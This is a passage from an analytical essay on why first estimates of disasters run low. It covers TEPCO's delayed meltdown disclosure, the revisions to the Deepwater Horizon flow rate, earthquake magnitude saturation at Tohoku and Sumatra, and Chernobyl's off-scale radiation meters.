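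TEPCO changed its position in May, after workers checked reactor 1's water gauge and found that the water was lower than the gauge had shown. As at Three Mile Island, a misleading water level had supported a lower estimate of the damage. On 15 May the company announced that most of the fuel in reactor 1 had melted and fallen to the bottom of the vessel within 16 hours of shutdown. On 24 May it published two scenarios for reactors 2 and 3. If their gauges were right, the cores had partly melted but stayed in place, and if not, most of the fuel had fallen.

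### TEPCO's defences

For years TEPCO said that it had avoided speculation and that "core melt" had no agreed definition. It gave this explanation to a technical committee in Niigata in 2012, according to TEPCO's *福島第一原子力発電所事故に係る通報・報告問題に関する当社の対策について* (2016). In February 2016, an employee found the 5 percent rule in the emergency manual. The company apologised in TEPCO's *Notification and Reporting Status at the Time of the Accident at Fukushima* (2016) for saying it had no basis for determining a meltdown. The Japan Times' *Tepco admits initial assessments Fukushima meltdowns wrong* (2016) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the company had estimated heavy damage by 14 March 2011.

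TEPCO next said that only a few headquarters employees who managed the manual had known about the rule, according to *TEPCO reveals only handful knew meltdown manual existed*. But one official said he had known the standard during the accident, according to *TEPCO official knew standard for meltdown at Fukushima*. He had been directing water into reactor 4's fuel pool and said it was not his place to declare a meltdown.

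The lawyers did not accept that the emergency team was unaware of the manual. Computer logs showed that team members had printed and opened it on 13 March, and the plant's notices used criteria that appeared only in the manual. The lawyers thought the team had very likely avoided writing "core melt" because the notices went to local governments by fax and would probably reach the press, but they found no direct proof of this motive.

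The argument about definitions has some merit. The lawyers agreed that "core melt" had no settled scientific meaning, and that crossing a reporting threshold did not prove that a core had melted on a large scale. They also thought it reasonable that TEPCO took until May to confirm the extent of the melting, because high radiation had delayed data collection. The delay broke no law, according to *TEPCO head blamed for late mention of ‘meltdown’*.

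TEPCO could still have said in March that some fuel had probably melted, a lower bound that its own rule supported. Instead, the company said on 8 April that the pellets seemed unlikely to have melted, though it could not be certain. This went beyond caution, because it contradicted what TEPCO's own figures implied.

TEPCO also argued that its wording had not affected the emergency work, because workers had to cool the cores whatever anyone called their condition, VOA reported. This is probably right. The lawyers likewise thought that the omission had hardly affected evacuation orders, because NISA's engineers could interpret the percentages and the order to clear everyone within 20 kilometres dated from 12 March. Town halls, however, received a notice of "55 percent core damage" with no explanation.

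By June 2016 TEPCO had stopped defending the omission. It said it had published only what it could state as definite fact, because it feared how seriously people would take the news, and had put the prime minister's office and the regulator ahead of local residents. Its president, Naomi Hirose, apologised for the previous leadership's conduct (TEPCO, 2016).

### Disbelief and silence

The operators at Three Mile Island did not believe the evidence of severe damage, while TEPCO's engineers drew the right conclusion about Fukushima but the company did not state it publicly. The mistake at Three Mile Island did more physical harm because the operators acted on it and deprived the core of water. The crews at Fukushima were trying to cool the reactors anyway, so the company's omission affected the people who had only its public statements to go by.

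The contrast applies only from 14 March. On the first night at Fukushima, staff made an error much like the one in Pennsylvania. They believed that reactor 1's emergency condenser was still cooling it, and they still reported this to the authorities after 1 p.m. on 12 March. According to the later analysis, most of the fuel had fallen to the bottom of the vessel that morning.

An instrument showing the valve's true position might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, but TEPCO already had its readings. In 2012 Japan replaced "core melt" in its reporting rules with radiation levels that indicate core damage. This change triggers a report earlier and avoids arguments over what counts as melting, but it does not prevent a company president from telling a colleague to leave out certain words.

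## First estimates without a tested method: the Deepwater Horizon oil flow

Engineers at Fukushima had radiation readings and a rule for interpreting them, but no meter measured the oil leaking from the Deepwater Horizon well, a mile under the surface of the Gulf of Mexico. In the first eight days, officials announced two estimates of the flow, one with no stated method and one that a government scientist had worked out by eye. Better methods already existed, and when scientists applied them, the official figure rose more than tenfold.

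| Date in 2010 | Official figure (barrels a day) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | No leak | Camera survey of the wellhead only |
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | Apparently BP, without documentation |
| 28 April | Up to 5,000 | One-page note by a government scientist |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 19,000 | Aerial imaging, video of the leaks, oil collected |
| 10 June | 20,000 to 40,000 | More video |
| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 | Video, sound and pressure readings |
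| 2 August | 62,000, falling to 53,000 | Pressure readings in a closed cap, reservoir models |

### From no leak to 5,000 barrels

The rig exploded on 20 April 2010. On the morning of 22 April, the Coast Guard told reporters that the rig was leaking 8,000 barrels of oil a day, and it sank later that morning. The next day Rear Admiral Mary Landry, the senior federal official in the response, told CBS News that no oil was coming from the wellhead or from the riser, the pipe that had connected the well to the rig.

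BP's remotely operated vehicles had not yet inspected the riser. Over the next 24 hours they followed it across the seabed and found two leaks, one at the broken end and the other at a kink just above the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on top of the well. The Coast Guard and BP then announced an estimate of 1,000 barrels a day. This is a better starting point for the seabed leak than the earlier 8,000, which described a burning rig. Using 8,000 as the first official estimate would make the revision factor about 8 instead of 62.

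Federal officials said that BP alone had produced the 1,000 figure, according to The Huffington Post's *Department Of Justice Investigates BP For Faulty Oil Spill Estimates* (2011). BP denied lowballing the spill and said the government was equally responsible for the early estimates.

The 5,000 figure came from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency for weather and the oceans. On 26 April one of its scientists sent Landry's scientific adviser an unsolicited one-page note. Two days later Landry announced that NOAA experts thought the flow could be as much as 5,000 barrels a day, but she didn't explain how they had arrived at the figure. Staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced it to the note, which used the speed of the oil leaving the riser. Reporters had guessed that NOAA judged the volume from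 the colour and area of the slick.

The scientist assumed that a mixture of oil and gas was leaving a hole 40 centimetres across at 15 centimetres a second, and that half of it was oil. A hole that size has an area of 0.126 square metres, so the calculation runs:

0.126 m² × 0.15 m/s × 86,400 seconds = about 1,630 m³ a day, or 10,200 barrels

At a speed of 15 centimetres a second, and with oil making up half the flow, the calculation gave 5,100 barrels of oil a day. The note gave a range of 7 to 30 centimetres a second for the speed and didn't explain the choice of 15. At 30, the same calculation gives 10,200 barrels a day, about twice the figure Landry announced. The scientist also left out the leak at the kink, and told the adviser that the flow might be above 10,000 barrels a day.

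The note contained a separate estimate that 10,000 barrels were floating on the surface. Doubling this to allow for oil that had evaporated or dispersed, then dividing by the four days since the rig sank, also gives 5,000 barrels a day. The scientist did not do this calculation, and warned that judging volume from a slick's appearance was "a highly unreliable process". Anyone who did it would have found that two unreliable methods gave the same figure.

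The scientist had called the figure of 5,000 barrels a day "very rough" and had sent it to warn officials that the leak was several times larger than 1,000. It remained the official estimate for a month, perhaps partly because of anchoring, the tendency of a first number to influence later judgments. The Commission's staff blamed the government's casual handling of the number rather than the scientist.

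### Measuring the plume

On 1 May Ian MacDonald, an oceanographer at Florida State University, estimated the leak at 26,500 barrels a day. He used a Coast Guard map of the slick and an established protocol for judging the thickness of oil by its colour. The method was unreliable for large spills, but his estimate was more likely to be too low than too high because he assumed that no oil had burned, evaporated or stayed below the surface.

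BP released the first video of the leak on 12 May. It was thirty seconds long and showed the broken end of the riser. Within a day, three scientists had used it to estimate the flow, each with a different way of finding the speed of the plume:

- Timothy Crone, a geophysicist at Columbia University, compared the brightness of two points in the plume, one downstream of the other, to find how long a pattern took to travel between them.
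- Eugene Chiang, an astrophysicist at Berkeley, compared the angle of the jet with the rate at which oil naturally rises through seawater.
- Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer at Purdue University, used particle image velocimetry, in which software follows recognisable swirls from one video frame to the next.

Multiplying the plume's speed by its cross-section gives the total flow of oil and gas. If half was oil, Crone's range was 25,000 to 50,000 barrels a day, Chiang's was 10,000 to 50,000, and Wereley's figure was about 36,000. None of these figures included the leak at the kink. BP released video of that leak on 18 May, and the next day, when the official estimate was still 5,000 barrels a day, Wereley told Congress that the two leaks together came to about 50,000.

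These techniques were established before the spill. Crone had published his in 2008 for measuring hot springs on the ocean floor, and Wereley had co-written a 2007 book on particle image velocimetry. The government could have asked for such help in April, since it had seen enough of the leak for its own scientist to guess how fast the oil was flowing.

BP told National Public Radio on 13 May that "there's no way to estimate the flow coming out of the pipe accurately". Yet on 1 May it had approached the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution about work on the blowout preventer that would have included measuring the flow. BP cancelled the work, saying it needed to concentrate on a containment dome.

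The Woods Hole team took its measurements on 31 May. A remotely operated vehicle carried a sonar, which mapped the size of each plume, and a Doppler instrument, which measured the speed of the oil and gas from the change in pitch of their echoes. The first estimate of the combined flow of oil and gas was 0.12 to 0.23 cubic metres a second, or about 65,000 to 125,000 barrels a day.

The government published the result in cubic metres on 10 June. The Commission's staff thought the news media ignored it because of the unit, but Winerman (2010) reported it for PBS NewsHour that evening in *Government Announces New, Higher Oil Flow Estimates*. Marcia McNutt, the director of the US Geological Survey, said the result could mean up to 50,000 barrels of oil a day but probably no more than 40,000.

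The Woods Hole team refined the data, found that oil made up 43.7 percent of the mixture, and estimated the flow at 59,200 barrels of oil a day, with 40,700 from the end of the riser and 18,500 from the kink.

By these figures, the April calculation's main error was the speed of the flow. Its estimates of the share of oil and the size of the hole were close, since the riser was about 50 centimetres wide inside but held a drill pipe and had a damaged mouth. For 40,700 barrels of oil a day to pass through a 40-centimetre hole, the mixture would have to move at about 1.4 metres a second, nine times the speed in the note. The omitted leak accounts for a further factor of about 1.5. The comparison is approximate because the measurements came five weeks later, and the kink may have leaked less in April. *Deepwater Horizon Release Estimate of Rate by PIV* (Aliseda, Bommer and colleagues, 2010) dated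 the start of that leak to about 1 May, although BP's vehicles had reportedly found it on 24 April.

Aliseda and the paper's other authors were the government's video team, which Wereley had joined. Their own estimates were also low. For the flow after 3 June, when BP cut off the riser, they gave a likely range of 35,000 to 45,000 barrels a day. Five members' estimates were statistically pooled into an interval of 23,000 to 49,000, which was supposed to have a 95 percent chance of containing the true rate. The government's final estimates for June are above that interval.

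Video shows only the outside of a plume, and the interior moves faster. Most of the experts corrected for this by multiplying the visible speed by 2 or by about 2.8, and the choice of multiplier was largely a matter of judgment. The mixture also changed within minutes from almost pure gas to what looked like pure oil, so a short clip could be unrepresentative.

Pressure readings avoided most of these problems. By mid-June a loose cap over the cut pipe was sending some of the oil up to a ship. The Department of the Interior's *U.S. Scientific Team Draws on New Data, Multiple Scientific Methodologies* (2010) credits Energy Secretary Steven Chu and the science team with insisting on pressure meters inside the cap. Chu's team combined the readings with the amount of oil the ship was collecting and an estimate of the share still escaping, and arrived at about 60,000 barrels a day. By then there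 was also only one leak to measure, instead of a broken pipe and several holes in a kink.

In July BP fitted a tight cap with valves. Before closing it completely, engineers let the oil out through a single side pipe, and scientists calculated a flow of 53,000 barrels a day from the pressure there. After the engineers shut that pipe, the pressure from the reservoir was about 2,000 pounds per square inch lower than expected. This showed how far the reservoir had run down, and scientists modelled backwards from it to estimate a flow of 62,000 barrels on the first day.

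### A minimum announced as a best estimate

The government had set up its Flow Rate Technical Group on 19 May, and McNutt soon became its leader. On 27 May, the U.S. Department of the Interior announced the group's "Preliminary Best Estimate" of 12,000 to 19,000 barrels a day. McNutt said this was the only range consistent with all three of the group's methods.

One team used images from a NASA aircraft to estimate that 130,000 to 270,000 barrels of oil were on the surface on 17 May. It assumed that responders and evaporation had removed a similar amount, and calculated a flow of 12,000 to 19,000 barrels a day. The video team estimated 12,000 to 25,000, which was described as a lower bound in the text of the announcement. The remaining estimate, calculated from oil collected through a tube, was a minimum of 11,000.

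The Commission's staff learned that the video team's range consisted only of its members' minimum estimates. A few members had also given maximums, several above 50,000 barrels a day. The government left out the maximums and did not release appendices that showed disagreement within the team.

The statement that only 12,000 to 19,000 barrels a day fitted all three methods was technically true but misleading. Two of the methods gave only minimums, which are consistent with any higher flow, so the 19,000 ceiling came entirely from the aerial survey. The survey aircraft could cover only part of the slick in a day, and the team had to assume that the rest was similar. The announcement also described higher flows as consistent with one team's data, when they were also consistent with the figure from the collection tube.

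The video team reasonably declined to give an upper limit because its members thought the footage was too short and too poor to support a reliable one. They asked BP for more footage. Their reason would have justified announcing "at least 12,000 barrels a day", but it did not justify labelling a range made largely from minimums a "best estimate".

Some members of the team told reporters that the range was only a lower bound, as Winerman noted, but news coverage did not always make this clear. The Associated Press' *Coast Guard's Allen concedes precise estimates of severity of Gulf oil spill*, published after the June revision, describes a possible flow of 2.1 million gallons (50,000 barrels) a day as twice the government's "previous worst-case estimate". The earlier worst case must therefore have been 25,000 barrels a day, which was actually the highest of the video team's minimums.

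On 10 June the group raised its range to 20,000 to 40,000 barrels a day. The range of 35,000 to 60,000 followed five days later. Its lower figure came from the group's work and its upper figure from Chu's pressure readings. Chu cautioned that the upper figure was less certain, but it was much closer to the government's final estimate.

### The worst-case figures

On the day of the May announcement, McNutt repeated the officials' claim that they had planned for a worst case. According to a Department of the Interior (2010) transcript, she told reporters that the scale of the response would have been the same whether the flow was 1,000 barrels a day or 100 times that.

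Officials had worst-case estimates of the flow. BP's drilling permit gave 162,000 barrels a day, which the Coast Guard reportedly did not find credible. On 23 April, the day Landry said there was no leak, a range of 64,000 to 110,000 appeared in an internal Coast Guard report and on a whiteboard in NOAA's Seattle war room. The Commission's staff could not determine who had calculated it or how. By early May, BP had lowered its worst-case estimate to 60,000.

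The government did not tell the public which worst case it was using. In late April or early May, NOAA asked the White House's Office of Management and Budget for permission to publish some of its long-term worst-case models, and the office refused. The staff based this account on interviews with officials.

The administration disputed the staff's criticism. It replied that two senior officials, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar and Admiral Thad Allen, had said publicly in early May that the worst case could be more than 100,000 barrels a day (Winerman, 2010, *Government Underestimated, Underreported Oil Spill Size*). By this account, the public had heard a worst-case figure. But stating that figure is not the same as publishing the models or saying which figure the response was using, and the reply does not rebut the account of the blocked release.

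There is also some evidence that the low estimates affected responders. Federal officials told The Huffington Post that the estimate of 1,000 barrels a day had made some federal and state responders complacent at the start. Equipment for collecting oil at the seabed also lagged behind the flow. In mid-June the cap could capture at most 18,000 barrels a day, and the government did not expect capacity to reach 60,000 until mid-July. This lag is weaker evidence, since the equipment might have taken that long to build even if BP had ordered it for the worst case in April.

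The strongest claim of harm concerned the "top kill", a failed attempt in late May to stop the well by pumping heavy mud into it. Mud alone may have been unable to stop the well if oil was flowing faster than about 15,000 barrels a day. Private claimants, two states and BP's contractors argued in court that if BP had been honest about the flow, the government would have rejected the top kill and tried a different way of capping the well.

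Judge Carl Barbier rejected this argument in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015). The top kill also injected debris to clog the leak, which might have worked at higher flows, and the main alternative risked rupturing the well underground. Government scientists had made their own assessment, and McNutt testified that nobody in government had any confidence in the 5,000 figure. Barbier concluded that nobody had shown that BP's false statements delayed the capping of the well.

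McNutt's testimony supports the defence of the engineering decisions but makes the public statements look worse. If nobody in government believed the figure, officials had little excuse for leaving it as the only official estimate for most of May.

### BP's statements and the fines

BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over a letter of 24 May 2010 to a House committee. The company admitted falsely suggesting that 5,000 barrels a day was the "most scientifically informed judgment" and that later estimates were consistent with that figure. It had also withheld its higher internal figures from the command running the response.

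BP also gave investors the 5,000 figure. According to the SEC (2012), the US financial markets regulator, it did so in three filings between 29 April and 4 May, when it already had at least five calculations or pieces of data pointing to a higher flow. Its internal data put the potential flow as high as 146,000. On the day of the last filing, BP officials told members of Congress in a briefing that the maximum flow would be 60,000 and the mid-range estimate was 40,000. BP paid $525 million to settle the SEC's charges.

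BP's admissions still stand even though David Rainey, the BP executive charged with lying to investigators, was acquitted. The judge had dismissed the charge of obstructing Congress partly because members of Congress could not be made to testify (Pipeline & Gas Journal, 2015), so the dismissal did not settle whether the statements to Congress were honest. In 2015, Barbier wrote that there was "no dispute that BP lied" about the amount of oil.

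BP had a financial reason to prefer a low estimate of the flow. The Clean Water Act sets a maximum fine per barrel spilled, about $1,000 to $4,300 depending on how culpable the spiller was, according to GOMURC's *3.19 Million Barrels Spilled, BP Faces $13.7 Billion in Fines* (2015). At the higher rate, BP could be fined up to $21.5 million for each day the well leaked 5,000 barrels, and up to $258 million for each day it leaked 60,000.

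This is only evidence of a possible motive. The fine would depend on a court's later finding, so a low public estimate in May 2010 could reduce the fine only if it influenced that finding or nobody took better measurements. BP's cancellation of the Woods Hole work would fit such a motive, but also the company's explanation that it was busy with the containment dome. The SEC's case suggests a more immediate reason for a low estimate, since investors were trying to judge how much the spill would cost the company.

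### The court's lower total

Each side had billions of dollars at stake when Barbier had to decide how much oil had escaped. The government argued for 5.0 million barrels and BP for 3.26 million, and he settled on 4.0 million. Both sides agreed to deduct 810,000 barrels that ships had collected before the oil touched the sea. The remaining 3.19 million barrels set the maximum fine at $13.7 billion. The government's total would have raised it to about $18 billion, and BP's would have lowered it to about $10.5 billion.

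One of the main disputes between BP and the government was over how easily the reservoir rock compressed. More compressible rock releases more oil for the same fall in pressure. BP's expert used a value from laboratory tests of rock samples. The government replied that 21 of the 44 samples had been too fragile to test, so the results covered only the strongest rock. It also pointed out that BP had used a value almost twice as high during the spill. Barbier thought that each side had exposed real weaknesses in the other's case, and that nobody could know the total precisely.

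His total of 4.0 million barrels averages about 46,000 a day over 87 days, compared with about 56,000 under the government's final 2010 estimates. The 36,000 a day in Pipeline & Gas Journal is lower because it counts only the oil that reached the sea. Measured against the court's total, the video team's pooled interval no longer looks too low. The original estimate of 1,000 barrels a day would have been revised upward by a factor of about 46 instead of 62, though the lower factor compares a first-day estimate with an average.

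BP also disputed that the leak had been shrinking. Its experts argued that cement and damaged equipment had held back the oil at first and then worn away over at least 35 days, so that the flow rose to about 45,000 barrels a day by July. The government's experts thought that these obstructions had little effect after the first few days. Barbier did not say which account he accepted. If BP was right, part of the rise in the official estimate reflected a growing leak, and the first figures were less wrong than they seem. But even by BP's account, 24,900 to 34,900 barrels a day were escaping by mid-May, five to seven times the official estimate at the time.

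## Readings that reach a ceiling: great earthquakes and other cases

No meter measured the oil leak in the Gulf, but when the Tohoku earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) was receiving real-time data from about 280 seismometers and had a routine method for calculating magnitude. Its first figure was 7.9, and the final one was 9.0. The instruments used for the first figure were working normally, but the method cannot measure earthquakes much above magnitude 8.

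### How a reading saturates

Suppose a rain gauge is a cylinder that holds 100 millimetres of water and then overflows.

| Rain that fell (mm) | 40 | 90 | 100 | 150 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge reading (mm) | 40 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*Saturation* occurs when the reading from an instrument, scale or test stops rising once the true value passes a ceiling. If a gauge's cylinder is full at 100, a reading of 100 is only a lower bound, but in a logbook it looks like an ordinary measurement to anyone who doesn't know the cylinder's height. A laboratory that can process only 100 virus tests a day has a similar ceiling, as does a benchmark on which an AI model answers every question correctly. INES also has a ceiling, and puts Fukushima and Chernobyl at the same top level.

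Other ceilings are gradual. A rain gauge that leaked above 80 millimetres might read 85 after 100 millimetres of rain and 90 after 400. Its readings would have no fixed maximum to reveal the fault. Earthquake magnitudes also saturate gradually.

### Why quick magnitudes stop rising

Most older magnitude scales use the height of the waves a seismometer records at a particular period, the time one wave takes to pass. JMA's quick magnitude uses the strongest shaking at periods up to about five seconds and is ready about three minutes after an earthquake.

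A large fault takes much longer than that to break. The Tohoku fault slipped for 150 seconds (Lay and Kanamori, 2011, *Insights from the great 2011 Japan earthquake*). Waves with periods of a few seconds come from one small part of the fault after another, so a larger fault shakes the ground for longer but hardly raises their peak. Waves with periods of minutes reflect the movement of the whole fault and keep growing with it. The source's "corner frequency" falls as earthquakes get larger, and a magnitude scale saturates once this frequency drops below the one it measures. The approximate ceilings below come mainly from the University of Trieste's graduate lecture *Seismic Magnitude*.

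| Magnitude | Wave period used | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Body-wave | 1 second | 6.5 |
| Local (Richter) | 0.1 to 1 second | 7 |
| Surface-wave | 20 seconds | 8 |
| JMA's quick magnitude | up to about 5 seconds | 8 to 8.5 |
| Moment | very long periods | none |

The Tohoku earthquake was especially easy to underestimate from short-period waves. Lay and Kanamori report that the strongest of these waves came from the deeper half of the fault, which slipped much less. The shallow part near the ocean trench slipped about 40 metres on average and produced the tsunami's highest peak, but gave off little short-period shaking.

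### Moment magnitude

Moment magnitude avoids the ceiling by measuring the movement of the fault instead of the height of a particular wave. It starts from the seismic moment:

M₀ = μ × A × D

Here μ is the stiffness of the rock, A is the area of fault that slipped, and D is the average slip. The magnitude is then:

Mw = (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1) ÷ 1.5

If a fault 500 kilometres long and 200 kilometres wide slips 10 metres on average, in rock with a stiffness of 4 × 10¹⁰ newtons per square metre, the earthquake has a moment of 4 × 10²² newton metres and a magnitude of 9.0. Doubling the area or the slip doubles the moment, however large the earthquake already is.

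Because of the 1.5 in the formula, each whole step in magnitude multiplies the moment by about 31.6, and the energy released rises in roughly the same proportion. The 1.1 steps between 7.9 and 9.0 therefore correspond to:

10^(1.5 × 1.1) = 10^1.65 = about 45

The Tohoku earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as a magnitude 7.9 earthquake. Dividing its magnitude, 9.0, by 7.9 would give a revision factor of only 1.14, which greatly understates the error.

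The moment takes longer to calculate because seismologists obtain it from very slow waves. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) uses about ten minutes of recordings. The whole process takes around 15 minutes, according to the agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013). A tsunami can reach parts of Japan's coast within a few minutes, so JMA issues its first warning without waiting for this more accurate figure.

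### The Tohoku warnings

The earthquake began at 14:46. JMA used the magnitude and location to find the closest match among more than 100,000 tsunamis it had already simulated. It issued the first warning at 14:49. The fault had stopped slipping about ten seconds earlier, so none of the later rise in estimated magnitude was due to the earthquake still growing.

| Time | Magnitude | Forecast for Miyagi | Forecast for Iwate and Fukushima | Basis of the change |
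|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:49 to 14:50 | 7.9 | 6 m | 3 m | Short-period waves |
| 15:14 | unchanged | over 10 m | 6 m | Offshore buoy |
| 15:30 to 15:31 | unchanged | over 10 m | over 10 m | Offshore buoys and coastal gauges |
| 16:00 | 8.4 | unchanged | unchanged | Quick method, recalculated |
| About 17:30 | 8.8 | unchanged | unchanged | Seismometers overseas |
| 13 March | 9.0 | no longer relevant | no longer relevant | Longer-period waves |

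JMA's quick estimate of 7.9 fell within the magnitude 7 to 8 range that researchers expected for an earthquake in the area, and the agency took this as a sign that the estimate was right. This was weak evidence, because the quick method could also give a result near 8 for a much larger earthquake.

The agency next tried to calculate a moment magnitude, but this time the seismometers themselves saturated. Those designed for long-period waves "swung past the maximum" everywhere except in Okinawa and the Ogasawara islands, far from the earthquake, according to the Asahi Shimbun's *March 11 quake overwhelmed agency's measurement tools*. Some in South Korea also went off the scale. JMA had to look for usable records from farther away, and calculated a magnitude of 8.8 about 50 minutes after the earthquake. It delayed publishing that figure because it had already raised its forecasts and was giving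 priority to the warnings.

A GPS buoy about 10 kilometres off the city of Kamaishi in Iwate supplied the evidence for the first correction when it recorded a sharp rise in sea level at around 15:10. JMA doubled the Iwate and Fukushima forecasts four minutes later, 28 minutes after the earthquake. In Ozaki (2011), *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake*, the buoys show the steep rise only 5 to 10 minutes before large waves reached the coast, so the correction may have given people near Kamaishi just a few minutes' notice. People elsewhere had perhaps a quarter of an hour, since Ozaki puts the first large waves at around 15:30.

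Even the second forecast for Iwate was too low. A tide gauge at Ofunato, in that prefecture, recorded 8.0 metres before the data stopped, and a later survey found traces of waves up to 16 metres high there. JMA correctly lists the gauge reading as a lower bound, "8.0 meters or higher".

Missing data from distant stations explained only part of the underestimate. JMA's quick method also had a ceiling that more data of the same kind could not remove. When JMA reran the method more than an hour later, it got a magnitude of 8.4, which still implied only about an eighth of the true energy.

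### A better figure at ten minutes

One of JMA's observatories had the right magnitude long before the first correction. Seven minutes after the earthquake, the Matsushiro observatory in Nagano estimated a magnitude of 8.9, and three minutes later it estimated 9.0, as Segawa reported in *Correct magnitude of March 11 quake not used in tsunami warnings*. It used a system developed for overseas earthquakes, which it was running on Japanese ones only as a trial. An agency official said head office could not have used the result even if someone had passed it on, because it was not part of the routine.

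The official had some reason for caution, since the Matsushiro method is prone to large errors. But JMA could have recognized that 7.9 might be too low without accepting 9.0. A warning to that effect at ten minutes would have come 18 minutes before the buoy-based update.

JMA's response in the first three minutes is harder to criticise given the evidence it had, though it could have been better prepared. Lay and Kanamori say that methods for sizing such earthquakes within minutes existed but were not yet in use in Japan. JMA later found that one method, based on instruments built for strong shaking, would have given a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds. On that finding, a nearly correct magnitude was technically possible in time for the first warning.

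### Whether the low forecast delayed evacuation

The low forecast probably delayed some people's evacuation. The Japan Meteorological Agency says that its forecast heights "may have" led people to think the waves would not top the seawalls, and "possibly contributed" to delays. Lay and Kanamori cite reports that many people did not leave at once because they trusted the walls. Neither source includes an estimate of how many would have left sooner if the forecast had been 10 metres, and some might have trusted the walls anyway.

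The first warning also put all three prefectures in the highest category, "Major Tsunami", so the category was right from the start and only the height estimate was too low. The category gave people a reason to leave at 14:49, and Lay and Kanamori think the warning undoubtedly saved thousands of lives. But a height in metres is easy to compare with a seawall, and 3 metres could sound safe to people behind a tall one.

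JMA also announced the first waves as gauges recorded them, including one of 0.2 metres, and it acknowledges that such figures may have led people to delay or abandon their evacuation. The readings were accurate, but higher waves were still coming. Some areas never received the corrected forecast because communication lines were down. JMA has since changed its rule so that it no longer bases the first forecast on a suspect magnitude.

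### Sumatra, 2004

Seismologists had seen the same failure on 26 December 2004, when an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami across the Indian Ocean. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii first put the earthquake's magnitude at about 8.0. The centre's director, Charles McCreery, said that staff had therefore expected the damage to be confined to Sumatra, according to Democracy Now!'s *Scientists Originally Underestimated Size of Earthquake* (2004). The accepted magnitude is now 9.1, so the first estimate again understated the energy by a factor of about 45. A 9.0 earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as an 8.0. The outlet described it as ten times more powerful, but that is the ratio of the seismic wave heights.

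Different methods gave very different magnitudes for this earthquake. USGS (2024), the US Geological Survey's account of that night, lists an automatic body-wave magnitude of 6.2 after 17 minutes, a moment magnitude of 8.2 ten minutes later, a surface-wave magnitude of 8.5 after an hour and 23 minutes, and a moment magnitude of 8.9 after six hours. The body-wave figure was close to that scale's ceiling. The 8.2 shows that early moment magnitudes can also be too low, even though that scale has no ceiling.

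The warning centre raised its own magnitude estimate to 8.5 about 40 minutes before waves reached Sri Lanka, India and Thailand, according to NOAA (2004). Its bulletin mentioned a possible tsunami only near the epicentre. A correct magnitude might have changed that wording, but the Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system, and it lacked both buoys and a way to warn people on the beaches. Saturation therefore explains only part of the failure.

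Initial magnitude estimates still come out low. In July 2025, seismologists first put an earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula at 8.0 and later raised it to 8.8, a 16-fold increase in estimated energy. Eos' *Magnitude 8.8 Earthquake Strikes Western Pacific* attributes such changes to new data but does not say whether saturation contributed. Japan raised its tsunami forecast from 1 metre to 3 metres, according to Prothom Alo's *Huge quake off Russia sparks Pacific tsunami warnings* (2025).

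### The radiation meters at Chernobyl

After reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, most of the radiation meters available to the staff could read no higher than 1,000 microroentgens a second. That converts to 3.6 roentgens an hour:

0.001 roentgens a second × 3,600 seconds = 3.6 roentgens an hour

Later estimates for the worst-hit parts of the building are about 5.6 roentgens a second, or 20,000 an hour, some 5,600 times the meters' limit of 3.6 an hour. A dose of about 500 roentgens received within a few hours is usually fatal. A worker would take almost six days to receive that much at the meters' limit, but only about 90 seconds in the worst areas.

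Radiation varied greatly from place to place. In the control room, meters measured 500 to 800 microroentgens a second on the left and in the centre, but went off the scale on the right. The scale ended at 1,000, so a reading of 1,000 meant only "at least 1,000".

V. G. Smagin, who took over the unit's shift that morning, left the control room at about 2 p.m., vomiting and close to fainting. In testimony reproduced in Military Review's *Chernobyl notebook. Part 4*, he recalls that medical staff asked about the radiation levels but could be told only that the readings stopped at a thousand microroentgens a second. Time's *Chernobyl* also reports that nobody could estimate the workers' doses because the instruments had gone off the scale.

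The plant did have meters with a far higher limit, up to 1,000 roentgens a second. One was buried in the rubble, and another failed when someone switched it on. By 4:30 a.m. staff had brought in another meter, but colleagues assumed it was faulty and dismissed its readings. By one common account, the low readings led the shift chief, Aleksandr Akimov, to believe that the reactor was intact. According to other testimony, Akimov told a colleague at about 3:40 a.m. that this was an accident of the highest class. The meters may therefore have misled some staff more than others.

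### How to recognise saturation

Repeated readings at an instrument's limit are the clearest sign that the true value may be higher. Radiation usually rises sharply as someone walks towards its source, so a meter that shows 1,000 in two successive corridors has probably reached its maximum. The maximum marked on the dial or listed in the manual will confirm whether it has.

When a measurement saturates gradually, readings do not cluster at one maximum value, so assessors need to check a different property of the event. JMA compared the Tohoku earthquake with the magnitude 8.0 earthquake off Tokachi in 2003. The short-period waves were of similar size, but the long-period waves were much larger in 2011, and strong shaking extended over about 700 kilometres instead of 300. Reports of how widely people felt strong shaking could therefore have cast doubt on the early estimate of 7.9, even without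 long-period seismometers.

An instrument with a longer range may also give a higher reading than the others. Matsushiro's 9.0 and the reading from the rejected meter at Chernobyl were both higher than the familiar readings, which were at or near their ceilings. In such cases, agreement among several short-range instruments is weak evidence that they are right, because they would all stop at about the same value. The longer-range instrument could still be faulty, so it helps to compare it with a short-range one in less extreme conditions, where their ranges overlap. If they agree there, the higher reading is more credible.

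Missing data from the nearest sensors can also be a warning. At Tohoku the closest long-period seismometers went off the scale, and the tsunami flooded or washed away tide gauges along the coast. Ordinary power cuts also stop instruments from reporting, so a gap alone doesn't prove that an event is severe. But if the worst conditions destroy the sensors, those that survive will tend to be in places with milder conditions, and their average reading will be too low. Ozaki notes that JMA had to rely mainly on surviving gauges when it decided to downgrade and cancel its tsunami warnings.

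## Deaths that early counts miss: storms, cold and heat

US authorities register almost every death, but a death enters a disaster's official toll only if someone links it to the disaster. After storms, cold spells and heat waves, nobody makes that link for many of the dead, so the official count leaves them out.

### How a death enters the toll

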